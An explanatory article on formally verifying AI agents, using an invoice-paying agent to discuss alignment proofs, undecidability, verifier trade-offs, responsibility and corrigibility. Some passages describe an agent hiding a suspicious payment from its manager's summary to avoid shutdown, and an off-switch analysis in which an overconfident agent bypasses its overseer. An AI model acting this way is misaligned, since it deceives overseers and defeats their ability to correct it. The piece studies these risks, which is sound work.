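# Can the alignment of a single AI agent be proved, and can formal models of its behaviour help decide who is responsible for harm?

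## What would it mean to prove that an agent is aligned?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Developers mostly do this by training a system until its behaviour looks right, then testing it on many cases. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, instead uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and aircraft software.

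AI systems that act on their own are a new subject for formal proof. In October 2026 Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which AI agents start and complete payments of business invoices without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). A mistake costs money immediately, and several companies are involved in each payment. A proof made in advance could rule out some of these mistakes, and the mathematics behind it might later help determine who is responsible for a loss.

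### The parts of an alignment theorem

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a thermostat or a language model with access to a bank account. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its action in each situation. A thermostat's policy can be written on one line, but a language model's policy is encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read it from them.

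A *formal model* is a mathematical description of an agent, its surroundings or both that is precise enough to prove theorems about. It typically lists the possible states of the world and the steps that lead from one to another. A *run* is one possible history in the model, made up of a starting state and a sequence of permitted steps. The *specification* is the precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. An *assumption* is something the proof requires to be true of the world, the inputs or other parties.

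A theorem about an agent's alignment then has this general form:

> Under assumptions A, every run of model M satisfies property P.

A computer can sometimes prove that every execution of an agent's software satisfies a property by searching through them all. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a program that explores all the executions of an agent's decision-making software and checks each against a logical property. If an execution violates the property, the program returns it as a counterexample. If there are too many executions to search, or infinitely many, someone has to find an argument that covers them all.

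A theorem's value depends heavily on its assumptions, A. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot searching for survivors after an earthquake. Without assumptions about its sensors, they can verify only what the robot has recorded: when it concludes that it can leave an area, it has recorded either that it found a person or that the area is empty. If they also assume that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, they can prove the stronger theorem that the robot will find a person or the area really is empty. If the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, the sensor assumption is false, so the stronger theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to that search.

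### Why testing gives a different kind of evidence

Testing checks only a sample of an agent's runs. If an agent breaks its specification in one run out of a thousand, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean tests support little more than the claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million runs would produce about a thousand violations. Großmann (2026) also notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times.

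The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble what the agent will meet in use. Attackers look for cases the testers missed, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice.

Statistical evidence can still be rigorous. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) divides what people want from a system into specific requirements and examines whether success on those used in training extends to ones the system has not encountered. It establishes how much independent evaluation is needed to support that conclusion. Evaluation cannot show that the failure rate is zero, whereas a theorem rules out failure in every run of its model. But the theorem applies to a description of the system, while testing exercises the real system, including its bugs.

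### An agent that pays invoices

This example is small enough to prove by hand. A company lets an agent pay its invoices, and the specification P is that the total paid never exceeds the total approved.

The model keeps two numbers, both in whole cents and both zero at the start. *Approved* is the sum of all the approvals on record, and *paid* is the sum of all the payments on record. Only three kinds of step can occur:

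- A manager approves an invoice for some amount x, and the software adds x to *approved*.
- The agent proposes a payment of y, and a check finds that *paid* + y is at most *approved*. The software adds y to *paid* and then sends the payment.
- The agent proposes a payment of y, and the check finds that *paid* + y is more than *approved*. The software refuses, and neither number changes.

Neither x nor y may be negative. (This matters more than it seems. If the software accepted a "payment" of minus $500, *paid* would fall and make room for $500 that nobody had approved.)

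The proof is by induction, which means showing that P holds at the start and that every step preserves it. P holds at the start because both numbers are zero. If *paid* ≤ *approved* before a step, there are three cases. An approval never lowers *approved*, so the inequality still holds. A payment of y passes the check only if the new total, *paid* + y, is at most *approved*. A refusal changes neither number. These are the only possible steps, so P holds after any number of them.

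For example, if managers approve $400 and $250, *approved* is $650. The agent pays $400. It then proposes $300, but the software refuses because that would bring the total to $700. When the agent proposes $250 instead, the payment goes out because the total is exactly $650.

The proof does not refer to the agent's policy. P holds even if the agent is a language model that nobody understands, acting on a forged email, because every proposal must pass the check before it reaches the bank. But P guarantees little. An agent that never pays anybody satisfies it, and so does one that sends the whole $650 to the wrong supplier, since the check compares only totals, not names. The model also has no step for cancelling an approval. If managers can cancel one after the agent has paid, *approved* can fall below *paid*, so whoever writes the model must add that step and forbid it when it would have this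 effect.

### What the invoice proof takes for granted

So far P concerns two numbers in a ledger. The company cares about its bank account, and to get from one to the other it needs a chain of inequalities:

> money that left the account ≤ *paid* ≤ *approved* ≤ approvals that managers really gave

The induction supplies only the middle link. The outer links rest on assumptions, and different parties control them.

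| Assumption | What would break it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval records are genuine | A forged approval, or one approval on record twice | The company, and the supplier of its approval software |
| The bank executes each payment once, for the stated amount | A retry after a lost confirmation, so that the money goes out twice | The bank or payment processor, and the developer who programs the retries |
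| Every payment passes through the check | A second set of bank credentials within the agent's reach | Whoever issues the credentials |
| One check finishes before the next begins | Two copies of the agent working from the same total | The developer |
| The running program matches the model | A bug in the code or in the tools that compile it | The developer and the makers of those tools |

The checks must run one at a time, which is easy to overlook. Suppose *approved* is $650, *paid* is $400, and two copies of the agent each propose a $250 payment at the same moment. Both checks read *paid* as $400, compute a new total of $650, and allow the payment. The company has then paid $900, which is $250 more than was approved.

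Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced a race of this kind with agents that share a budget for calls to a language model. The unprotected program overspent in all 30 trials, while three versions with proper safeguards never did. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets in real use from 2023 to 2026. In one case, a user spent $235 in four days. Nobody stopped any of the overruns before a user had paid for it.

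Khan's own remedy is the closest published parallel to the invoice proof. Before each call, the program reserves an upper estimate of the cost and refuses the call if the reservation would break the cap. Khan's theorem has the same chain shape: the sum of the actual costs is at most the sum of the reservations, which is at most the cap. It holds if

- the estimates of input length are never too low,
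- the provider keeps to the requested limit on output length,
- the charges that the provider reports are no lower than what it bills,
- prices stay fixed during the session, and
- the numbers stay small enough for the computer's arithmetic.

The provider fully controls three of these five conditions, and the person relying on the theorem can do little about them. The condition on output length is already false for some products, because providers of "reasoning" models bill for hidden text that the limit does not cover. Khan therefore excludes those models from the theorem. Khan also proves the result for an abstract machine and leaves open whether the compiled program preserves it. A series of 160 live runs produced no violation, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from testing rather than proof.

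It also matters whether spending is recorded before or after the agent acts. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens, with a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. The system deducts from the agent's allowance before the action runs, and a failed attempt still counts against the allowance. The invoice model likewise adds y to *paid* before sending the money. If the connection drops halfway, the ledger may show too much spending but never too little. The drawback is that a genuine invoice can sit unpaid until a person corrects the record.

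Agenra relies on assumptions much like the invoice agent's. Its theorems assume calls happen one at a time, its users must describe correctly what each tool does, and the layer that translates between Lean and the rest of the software has not been proved correct.

### Four properties that people call alignment

Whether the invoice agent is aligned depends on the definition of alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common one, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should all be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice research deals only with behaviour. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers often disagree about what they are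 trying to align, and on one conception alignment is just the reliable execution of users' tasks. For a proof, it helps to sort the definitions by what a specification would have to mention.

A specification for **obeying a fixed prohibition** mentions only things that the software already records, so a program can check the record of a run for violations. The invoice rule is one example. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists others for AI agents, including limits on cost, bans on particular tools or destinations, and bans on leaking data. Rules about order, such as "authenticate before transfer", can be checked in the same way.

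**Deferring to people.** *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it. Prohibiting the agent from sending payments after a manager presses stop is not enough to specify this, because the agent could comply by making sure that the manager never wants to press stop, for instance by leaving a suspicious payment out of the daily summary. To exclude that, the specification has to compare what the manager did with what the manager would have done after reading an honest summary. This comparison relies on a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would or might have happened if something had been different. The model must therefore include an account of how managers decide, which cannot be found in a ledger.

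**Pursuing the intended goal.** An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition, so prohibitions alone cannot specify what the company wants the agent to do. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore evaluate safety and useful completion separately, since a monitor that blocked every message would be safe but would fail the task. One can add a requirement that the agent eventually pays every approved invoice, but this still doesn't match what the company intends. If the company learns that the goods never arrived, it does not want to pay for them, even if the invoice was approved.

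Intentions are generally hard to pin down. Großmann points out that nobody can observe them directly, and that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. People can also revise their intentions in hindsight, since almost any result can pass for "unintended" after a loss. Großmann wants the target fixed beforehand and compares this with negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time. A theorem also needs a target fixed in advance, because P has to be written down before anybody can prove it. The drawback is that the proof doesn't cover wishes nobody wrote down.

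**Acting on human values.** A small supplier close to bankruptcy asks for early payment, but paying it would leave the company short for next week's wages. Reasonable people will disagree about what the agent should do, and one person may see reasons for both answers. Values also change over time, and Großmann argues that AI systems may help to change them, so the standard changes while the agent is in use. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which would avoid having to choose one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that somebody must then define the fair process. That may well be easier, since courts and elections already run on written procedures. But a proof would still need principles precise enough to state in a theorem, and principles that many people can agree on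 tend to be vague.

Großmann concludes that alignment with human values or intentions is not well defined, but accepts that people can write down narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to approved actions. The invoice rule is one such target. Even when the target is precise, there may be no general procedure for proving that an arbitrary agent meets it.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the bank executes the $250 payment twice, so that $900 leaves the account although only $650 was approved. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", adapting a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

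*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the invoice case, one such set contains the $400 already paid, the agent's instruction to pay $250, and the bank's execution of that instruction twice. If the bank had executed it only once, the total would have been $650, and without the instruction it would have been $400. So the bank and the agent are both causes, although the agent did what it should have done.

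*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. The agent's task was to pay approved invoices. Under any ordinary contract, the bank had a duty to execute each instruction once.

*Legal liability* means that a court can punish a party or order it to pay compensation. To prove negligence in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability usually also requires a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

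*Moral responsibility* has two layers in this scheme. A person is the author of an outcome if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have failed in a moral duty or taken less care than others are entitled to expect. A bank engineer who saw the duplication fault in testing and kept quiet would probably meet both conditions, while one who could not have foreseen it would meet neither.

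The senses of responsibility depend on one another. In Porter and colleagues' account, nobody can be liable for an outcome, or be its moral author, without being a cause of it. Liability also requires a legal duty, so finding a cause does not establish that anyone is liable. Porter and colleagues also hold that AI systems can bear only causal responsibility and responsibility for tasks. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. An investigator looking for someone to hold liable or to blame therefore has to look beyond the agent to people and institutions.

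A model built for a proof before deployment may also help investigators after a harm. If the theorem is correct and P failed anyway, some assumption must have been false, and the list of assumptions shows who controlled it. If investigators can reconstruct the run from a log, they can also change one party's act in the model to see whether the harm would still have occurred. Or they can check whether the agent's own information showed the danger when it acted, along the lines Fisher and colleagues propose.

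## Is there a general procedure for proving alignment?

The invoice proof worked because someone found an argument for that particular system. A general procedure would take the code of any agent and a specification, and always answer correctly whether the agent satisfies the specification. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no such procedure exists for programs in general. Since 2024 several authors have applied this result to AI, and some conclude that nobody can certify a highly capable system as aligned. Their theorems depend on assumptions about memory, time and the range of systems a verifier must handle, and real agents meet only some of these assumptions.

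### Rice's theorem

A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop later or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. A short modern version of the proof starts by assuming that a program H can always tell correctly whether a program will eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

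In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property P that meets two conditions:

- Whether a program has P depends only on its behaviour, meaning its output for each input, and not on the wording of its code.
- At least one program has P, and at least one lacks it.

No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether it has P. ("The code has fewer than 100 lines" fails the first condition, and a computer can check it easily.)

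For the proof, let P be "behaves acceptably", and suppose for now that a program that never answers is unacceptable. Choose any acceptable program G. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, build a new program Q that does the following with every request:

1. Q sets the request aside and runs M on w, keeping the results hidden.
2. If M stops, Q handles the request exactly as G would.

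If M halts on w, Q behaves like G, only more slowly, so Q is acceptable. If M runs forever, Q never reaches the second step and never answers anyone, so Q is unacceptable. A computer can write Q from the code of M and G without first determining whether M halts. A verifier that was correct for every program could therefore be used on Q to determine whether M halts on w. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

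A program that does nothing obeys a prohibition, so for prohibitions we replace G with a program that breaks the prohibition. Q then misbehaves exactly when M halts, so a perfect verifier would again solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues used this version in 2021 to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will harm people, and they made a similar argument about whether people can contain such a system.

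Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that running a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a prohibition, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that obeys. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies, or violation for every program that doesn't. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and a thousand prompt answers do not guarantee that the next customer will get one.

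One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. The program is only a few lines long and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle's test run got past two million without finding such a number, but that doesn't rule out a larger one.

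### Building alignment into the architecture

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment directly. They assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Whether an arbitrary model is aligned in this sense is undecidable, by the argument above. (Their sketch of the proof leaves one step unstated, that a model that never answers counts as misaligned.)

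They conclude that developers should stop trying to establish a model's alignment after it has been trained. Developers can instead start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

Their simplest design is a filter. The model produces an output and the judge checks it. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a fixed, approved output instead, so the whole system satisfies the judge whatever the model does. The check in the invoice example is this kind of filter, with refusal as the fixed output. It needs the history of payments as well as the current proposal, since a $250 payment can be acceptable alone and still take the total over the limit.

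The filter works only if the model finishes, because otherwise the judge has nothing to check. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, since it takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. But an agent calls its model in a loop, and that loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to have a built-in limit, such as a step counter, that forces it into a final state.

This is more than a prohibition requires. The invoice agent can run for years because the induction covers any number of steps, provided each check finishes. A limit on the whole run does make other properties decidable in principle, such as the duty to answer every request by a deadline. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the harder problem. Their guarantee depends on how well the judge's criteria define an acceptable output.

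### Why finiteness alone does not help

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it receives no new input it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Exhaustive search can then decide every question about its behaviour. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that today's language models fall outside Rice's theorem for this reason, since they have fixed input lengths and finite precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that an idealised version of the transformer, the network behind language models, can carry out any computation, but this version accepts inputs of any length, which today's models do not.

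Testing every possible input is infeasible, though. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

Running a program for T steps always shows whether it does something forbidden in those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is never wrong must also take about T steps on some programs, give or take a constant factor. To see why, suppose a faster checker were always right. Somebody could write a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough to leave time for this, its prediction is wrong.

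Pérez-Acle built such a program against each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time, were always wrong.

### How hard are neural networks to verify?

A proof does not have to go through inputs one by one. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny network that computes the larger of two numbers, x and y. It uses three ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is

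> max(x − y, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(−y, 0)

The last two terms always add up to y. If x is larger than y, the total is (x − y) + y = x. Otherwise, it is 0 + y = y. Checking these two cases proves that the output is at least as large as both x and y for infinitely many inputs.

Bollig's second network has the same layout with less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. Given 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, and given 4 and 9 it outputs 9.026, so it seems to satisfy the same specification. But given 4 and 93 it outputs 92.79, which is too small.

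Each ReLU neuron is either on or off. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. Three neurons give at most eight combinations, but 300 give up to 2^300, or about 10^90. In practice, many combinations never occur, and good software skips others.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly confirm a violation once someone has found it, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one, if one exists, in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this assumption, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

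Agents make matters worse because they act repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, where each output becomes the next input. They ask whether such a network can ever reach a forbidden region, and the difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the size of the problem grows in proportion to the limit, the question is NP-complete.
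- If the limit is an ordinary number, so that 20 digits can allow nearly 10^20 steps, the question is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, even if P = NP.
- If there is no limit, the question is undecidable.

So a very small network is enough to produce undecidability. But the proof stores a computer's entire memory in the digits of a single number, which requires exact arithmetic. Real networks round their numbers to a few bytes, so the undecidability does not carry over to them.

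Transformers remain hard to check even with rounding. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position in the text draws on just one other position, whereas real transformers take a weighted average over many. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is the same kind of problem as deciding whether any prompt leads to a forbidden output. The paper proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

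The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check a very large count. For each n, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, which no real system could receive. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers inputs of limited length. It shows that, for a transformer with two attention layers and finite arithmetic, proving that no input within the limit produces a given output is co-NP-complete. This is much easier than an EXPSPACE-complete problem, but it still has no polynomial-time solution if P ≠ NP.

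### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. A *sound* verifier never certifies an agent that violates the specification, and a *complete* verifier certifies every agent that satisfies it. Agarwal calls a verifier *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time.

A method can have any two of these properties. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers and data can be made true, can be sound and complete for ReLU networks but may take exponential time. Methods that calculate rough bounds on a network's output are sound and fast but fail to certify some good networks. A program that certifies every network is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also certifies the bad ones. Agarwal groups benchmark scores with this kind of unsound method, because a model can score well and still misbehave outside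 the benchmark.

One of Agarwal's two arguments combines Rice's theorem, for systems that can carry out any computation, with the 2017 hardness result for ReLU networks. This argument establishes the trade-off if P ≠ NP, but Agarwal overstates the hardness by claiming it for "any non-trivial alignment property". For example, "the output is positive when every input is zero" is a non-trivial property that can be checked by running the network once.

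The other argument is that a finite number of observations cannot always certify an aligned system. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 if a number between 0 and 1 exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output on almost every number, including the test points 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A sound verifier that relies on these tests must therefore reject the aligned system along with the misaligned one. More tests can narrow the range of thresholds around 0.05 that remains unresolved, but no finite number can eliminate it.

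This is a good account of testing from outside, and it holds however powerful the tester's computer is. But Agarwal applies it to every fast verifier, and one that can read the system's code could just compare the threshold with 0.05. Developers have their own models' weights, so the argument from finite observation doesn't apply to them. They still face the trade-off, because the hardness argument is enough to establish it.

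Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, sound method that calculates bounds could certify the property on 49% of the square, but at 64% the result was inconclusive. This shows only the weakness of one method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trade-off. Each of the 32 neurons switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines can cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, which a computer could check exactly in moments. The network might also violate the property somewhere, since it was right on only 95% of the points on a test grid.

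### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, even for finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but shows that this problem can be PSPACE-hard. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The theorem's stronger claim, that solving it takes exponential time, does not follow. Certifying safety on every possible finite machine at once is undecidable, but a company deploying an agent rarely needs to do that, since it has a particular machine or at most a known range of them.

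Gumbau Mezquita's answer is that a general AI would rewrite itself and could turn into any of these systems. A further theorem therefore asks whether a property P will survive a self-modification. It proves that no algorithm can decide this for every program, under three main assumptions:

- A program that never answers lacks P, and still lacks it after the modification.
- The modification depends only on behaviour, so two programs that behave alike before it also behave alike after it.
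- The modification makes at least one program that has P lose it.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, "the modification leaves P as it was". The second assumption ensures that this property depends only on behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't.

The second assumption fits neural networks badly. Two networks can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same further training, because their weights differ. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, therefore argues that tests of a model's outputs cannot guarantee that it stays aligned after an update. It cites evidence that further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can remove a model's safety guardrails. The theorem does not describe such updates, but their effects are still hard to predict. Löb's theorem, which limits what a logical system can prove about the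 reliability of its own proofs, creates a separate problem for an agent that has to approve its own successor.

The lack of an algorithm that works for all programs does not prevent a proof about one of them. The theorem therefore does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The company in the invoice example could replace its language model every week, and the limit on spending would still hold, as long as no update can alter the check or get around it.

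Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would need to be as general as the system it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. That may be true of a supervisor that must predict everything an agent will do, but one that enforces a spending limit only has to add each proposed purchase to the amount already spent and compare the total with the limit.

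### What a sound verifier can still do

These theorems show that every fast, sound verifier fails to certify some good agents. If the agents can be arbitrary programs, this is true of every sound verifier, fast or slow. The theorems do not show that any particular agent is among those missed. Großmann cites many of these results to argue that alignment is not solvable, but agrees that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

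Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that a given sound verifier cannot certify. The program searches for that verifier's certificate of the program's safety, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound verifier can never certify the program, because the program would then do the forbidden thing, so the program searches forever and stays safe. Anyone who knows that the verifier is sound can prove this in a few lines, so the program's safety is still provable by other means.

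Engineers already use sound verifiers that reject some good programs. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs may run inside the core of an operating system and admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes the general requirement as a checkable list that contains every program the verifier must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program.

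The number of good programs lost this way depends on the method. Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language as safe or unsafe, without a mistake. A much cruder rule, which admits only systems in which the forbidden action does not appear at all, accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

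Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is weak evidence about AI agents, which are far larger and are trained rather than randomly generated. An attacker who knows how the verifier works would also look for programs it gets wrong.

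Restricting the design can make verification easier. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that whether a state-space model, an alternative to a transformer, accepts at least one input is undecidable in general but decidable under two restrictions that suit practical use. Bergsträßer and colleagues' hardness proof depends on transformers encoding enormous counters, so they suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot do this. They write that transformers remain "largely out of reach" of practical verification for now, unlike simpler networks.

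A company can still refuse to deploy any agent that its verifier rejects. This will exclude some good agents, and developers who want approval will have to build agents that are easy to prove things about. For an agent that contains a language model, this currently means proving something about the software around the model, as the invoice proof does, and leaving the model unverified.

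## Can an agent be designed so that its deference to people is provable?

Software around an agent can block a payment, but it cannot prevent the agent from persuading a manager not to press the stop button. Some researchers therefore try to design an agent's goals so that accepting correction is always its best option, and then prove this in a formal model. They describe the goals with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

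Nate Soares and colleagues set out the usual criteria for corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from asking, does not bring about its own shutdown, passes these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not bring about its own shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

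### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine when uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. Their agent tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. Once it has thought of an action, it can take the action at once, propose it and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Shutdown is worth 0, whether the person or the agent causes it.

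Suppose the agent believes an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person knows which case applies and never makes a mistake, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the agent does better by waiting, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

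Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting is worth

> 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the agent gets a higher expected utility by bypassing the person.

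More generally, if the agent believes with probability p, above one half, that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. So when the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 99% sure defers only if it thinks the person errs less than 1% of the time.

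In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the error rate differ between good and bad actions, which matters for real oversight. A manager who approves everything never blocks a good action, but in the example, waiting for this manager's decision is worth exactly 2, the same as acting at once, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is sure to decide correctly.

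The result depends on three demanding assumptions. The agent must already be trying to maximise the person's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. The agent must also be uncertain to the right degree. If designers made it as uncertain as possible, it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Finally, the person's decision must be the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

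They also argue that deference should have limits, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off. That is reasonable when the agent's confidence is justified. But the agent relies on its own estimates of p and e, so if it is wrongly confident, or wrongly thinks its managers are careless, it will bypass them when they most need to intervene. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that an overconfident agent or an irrational person weakens the result.

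### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a reason to defer that does not depend on the person's judgement. The agent's utility function has five terms:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch works as well as it would have if the agent had done nothing, otherwise negative |
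| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 if anything is false |
| Low impact | 0 if a chosen set of measures stays where it would have been without the agent, otherwise a penalty of up to 1 |
| Task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the result is |

Each term has a weight, from a₁ for deference down to a₅ for the task, and the agent maximises the weighted sum. The weights must decrease down the list and must also satisfy three conditions, in which c is the smallest possible impact penalty above zero:

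> a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + B·a₅
> a₃ > a₄/2 + B·a₅
> a₄ > 2B·a₅/c

For example, if B and c are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three. The worst total for an agent that waits is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, when it lies, has the maximum impact and fails at the task. The best total for an agent that acts without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher. Similar sums show that telling the truth always scores higher than lying, and low impact always scores higher than high impact.

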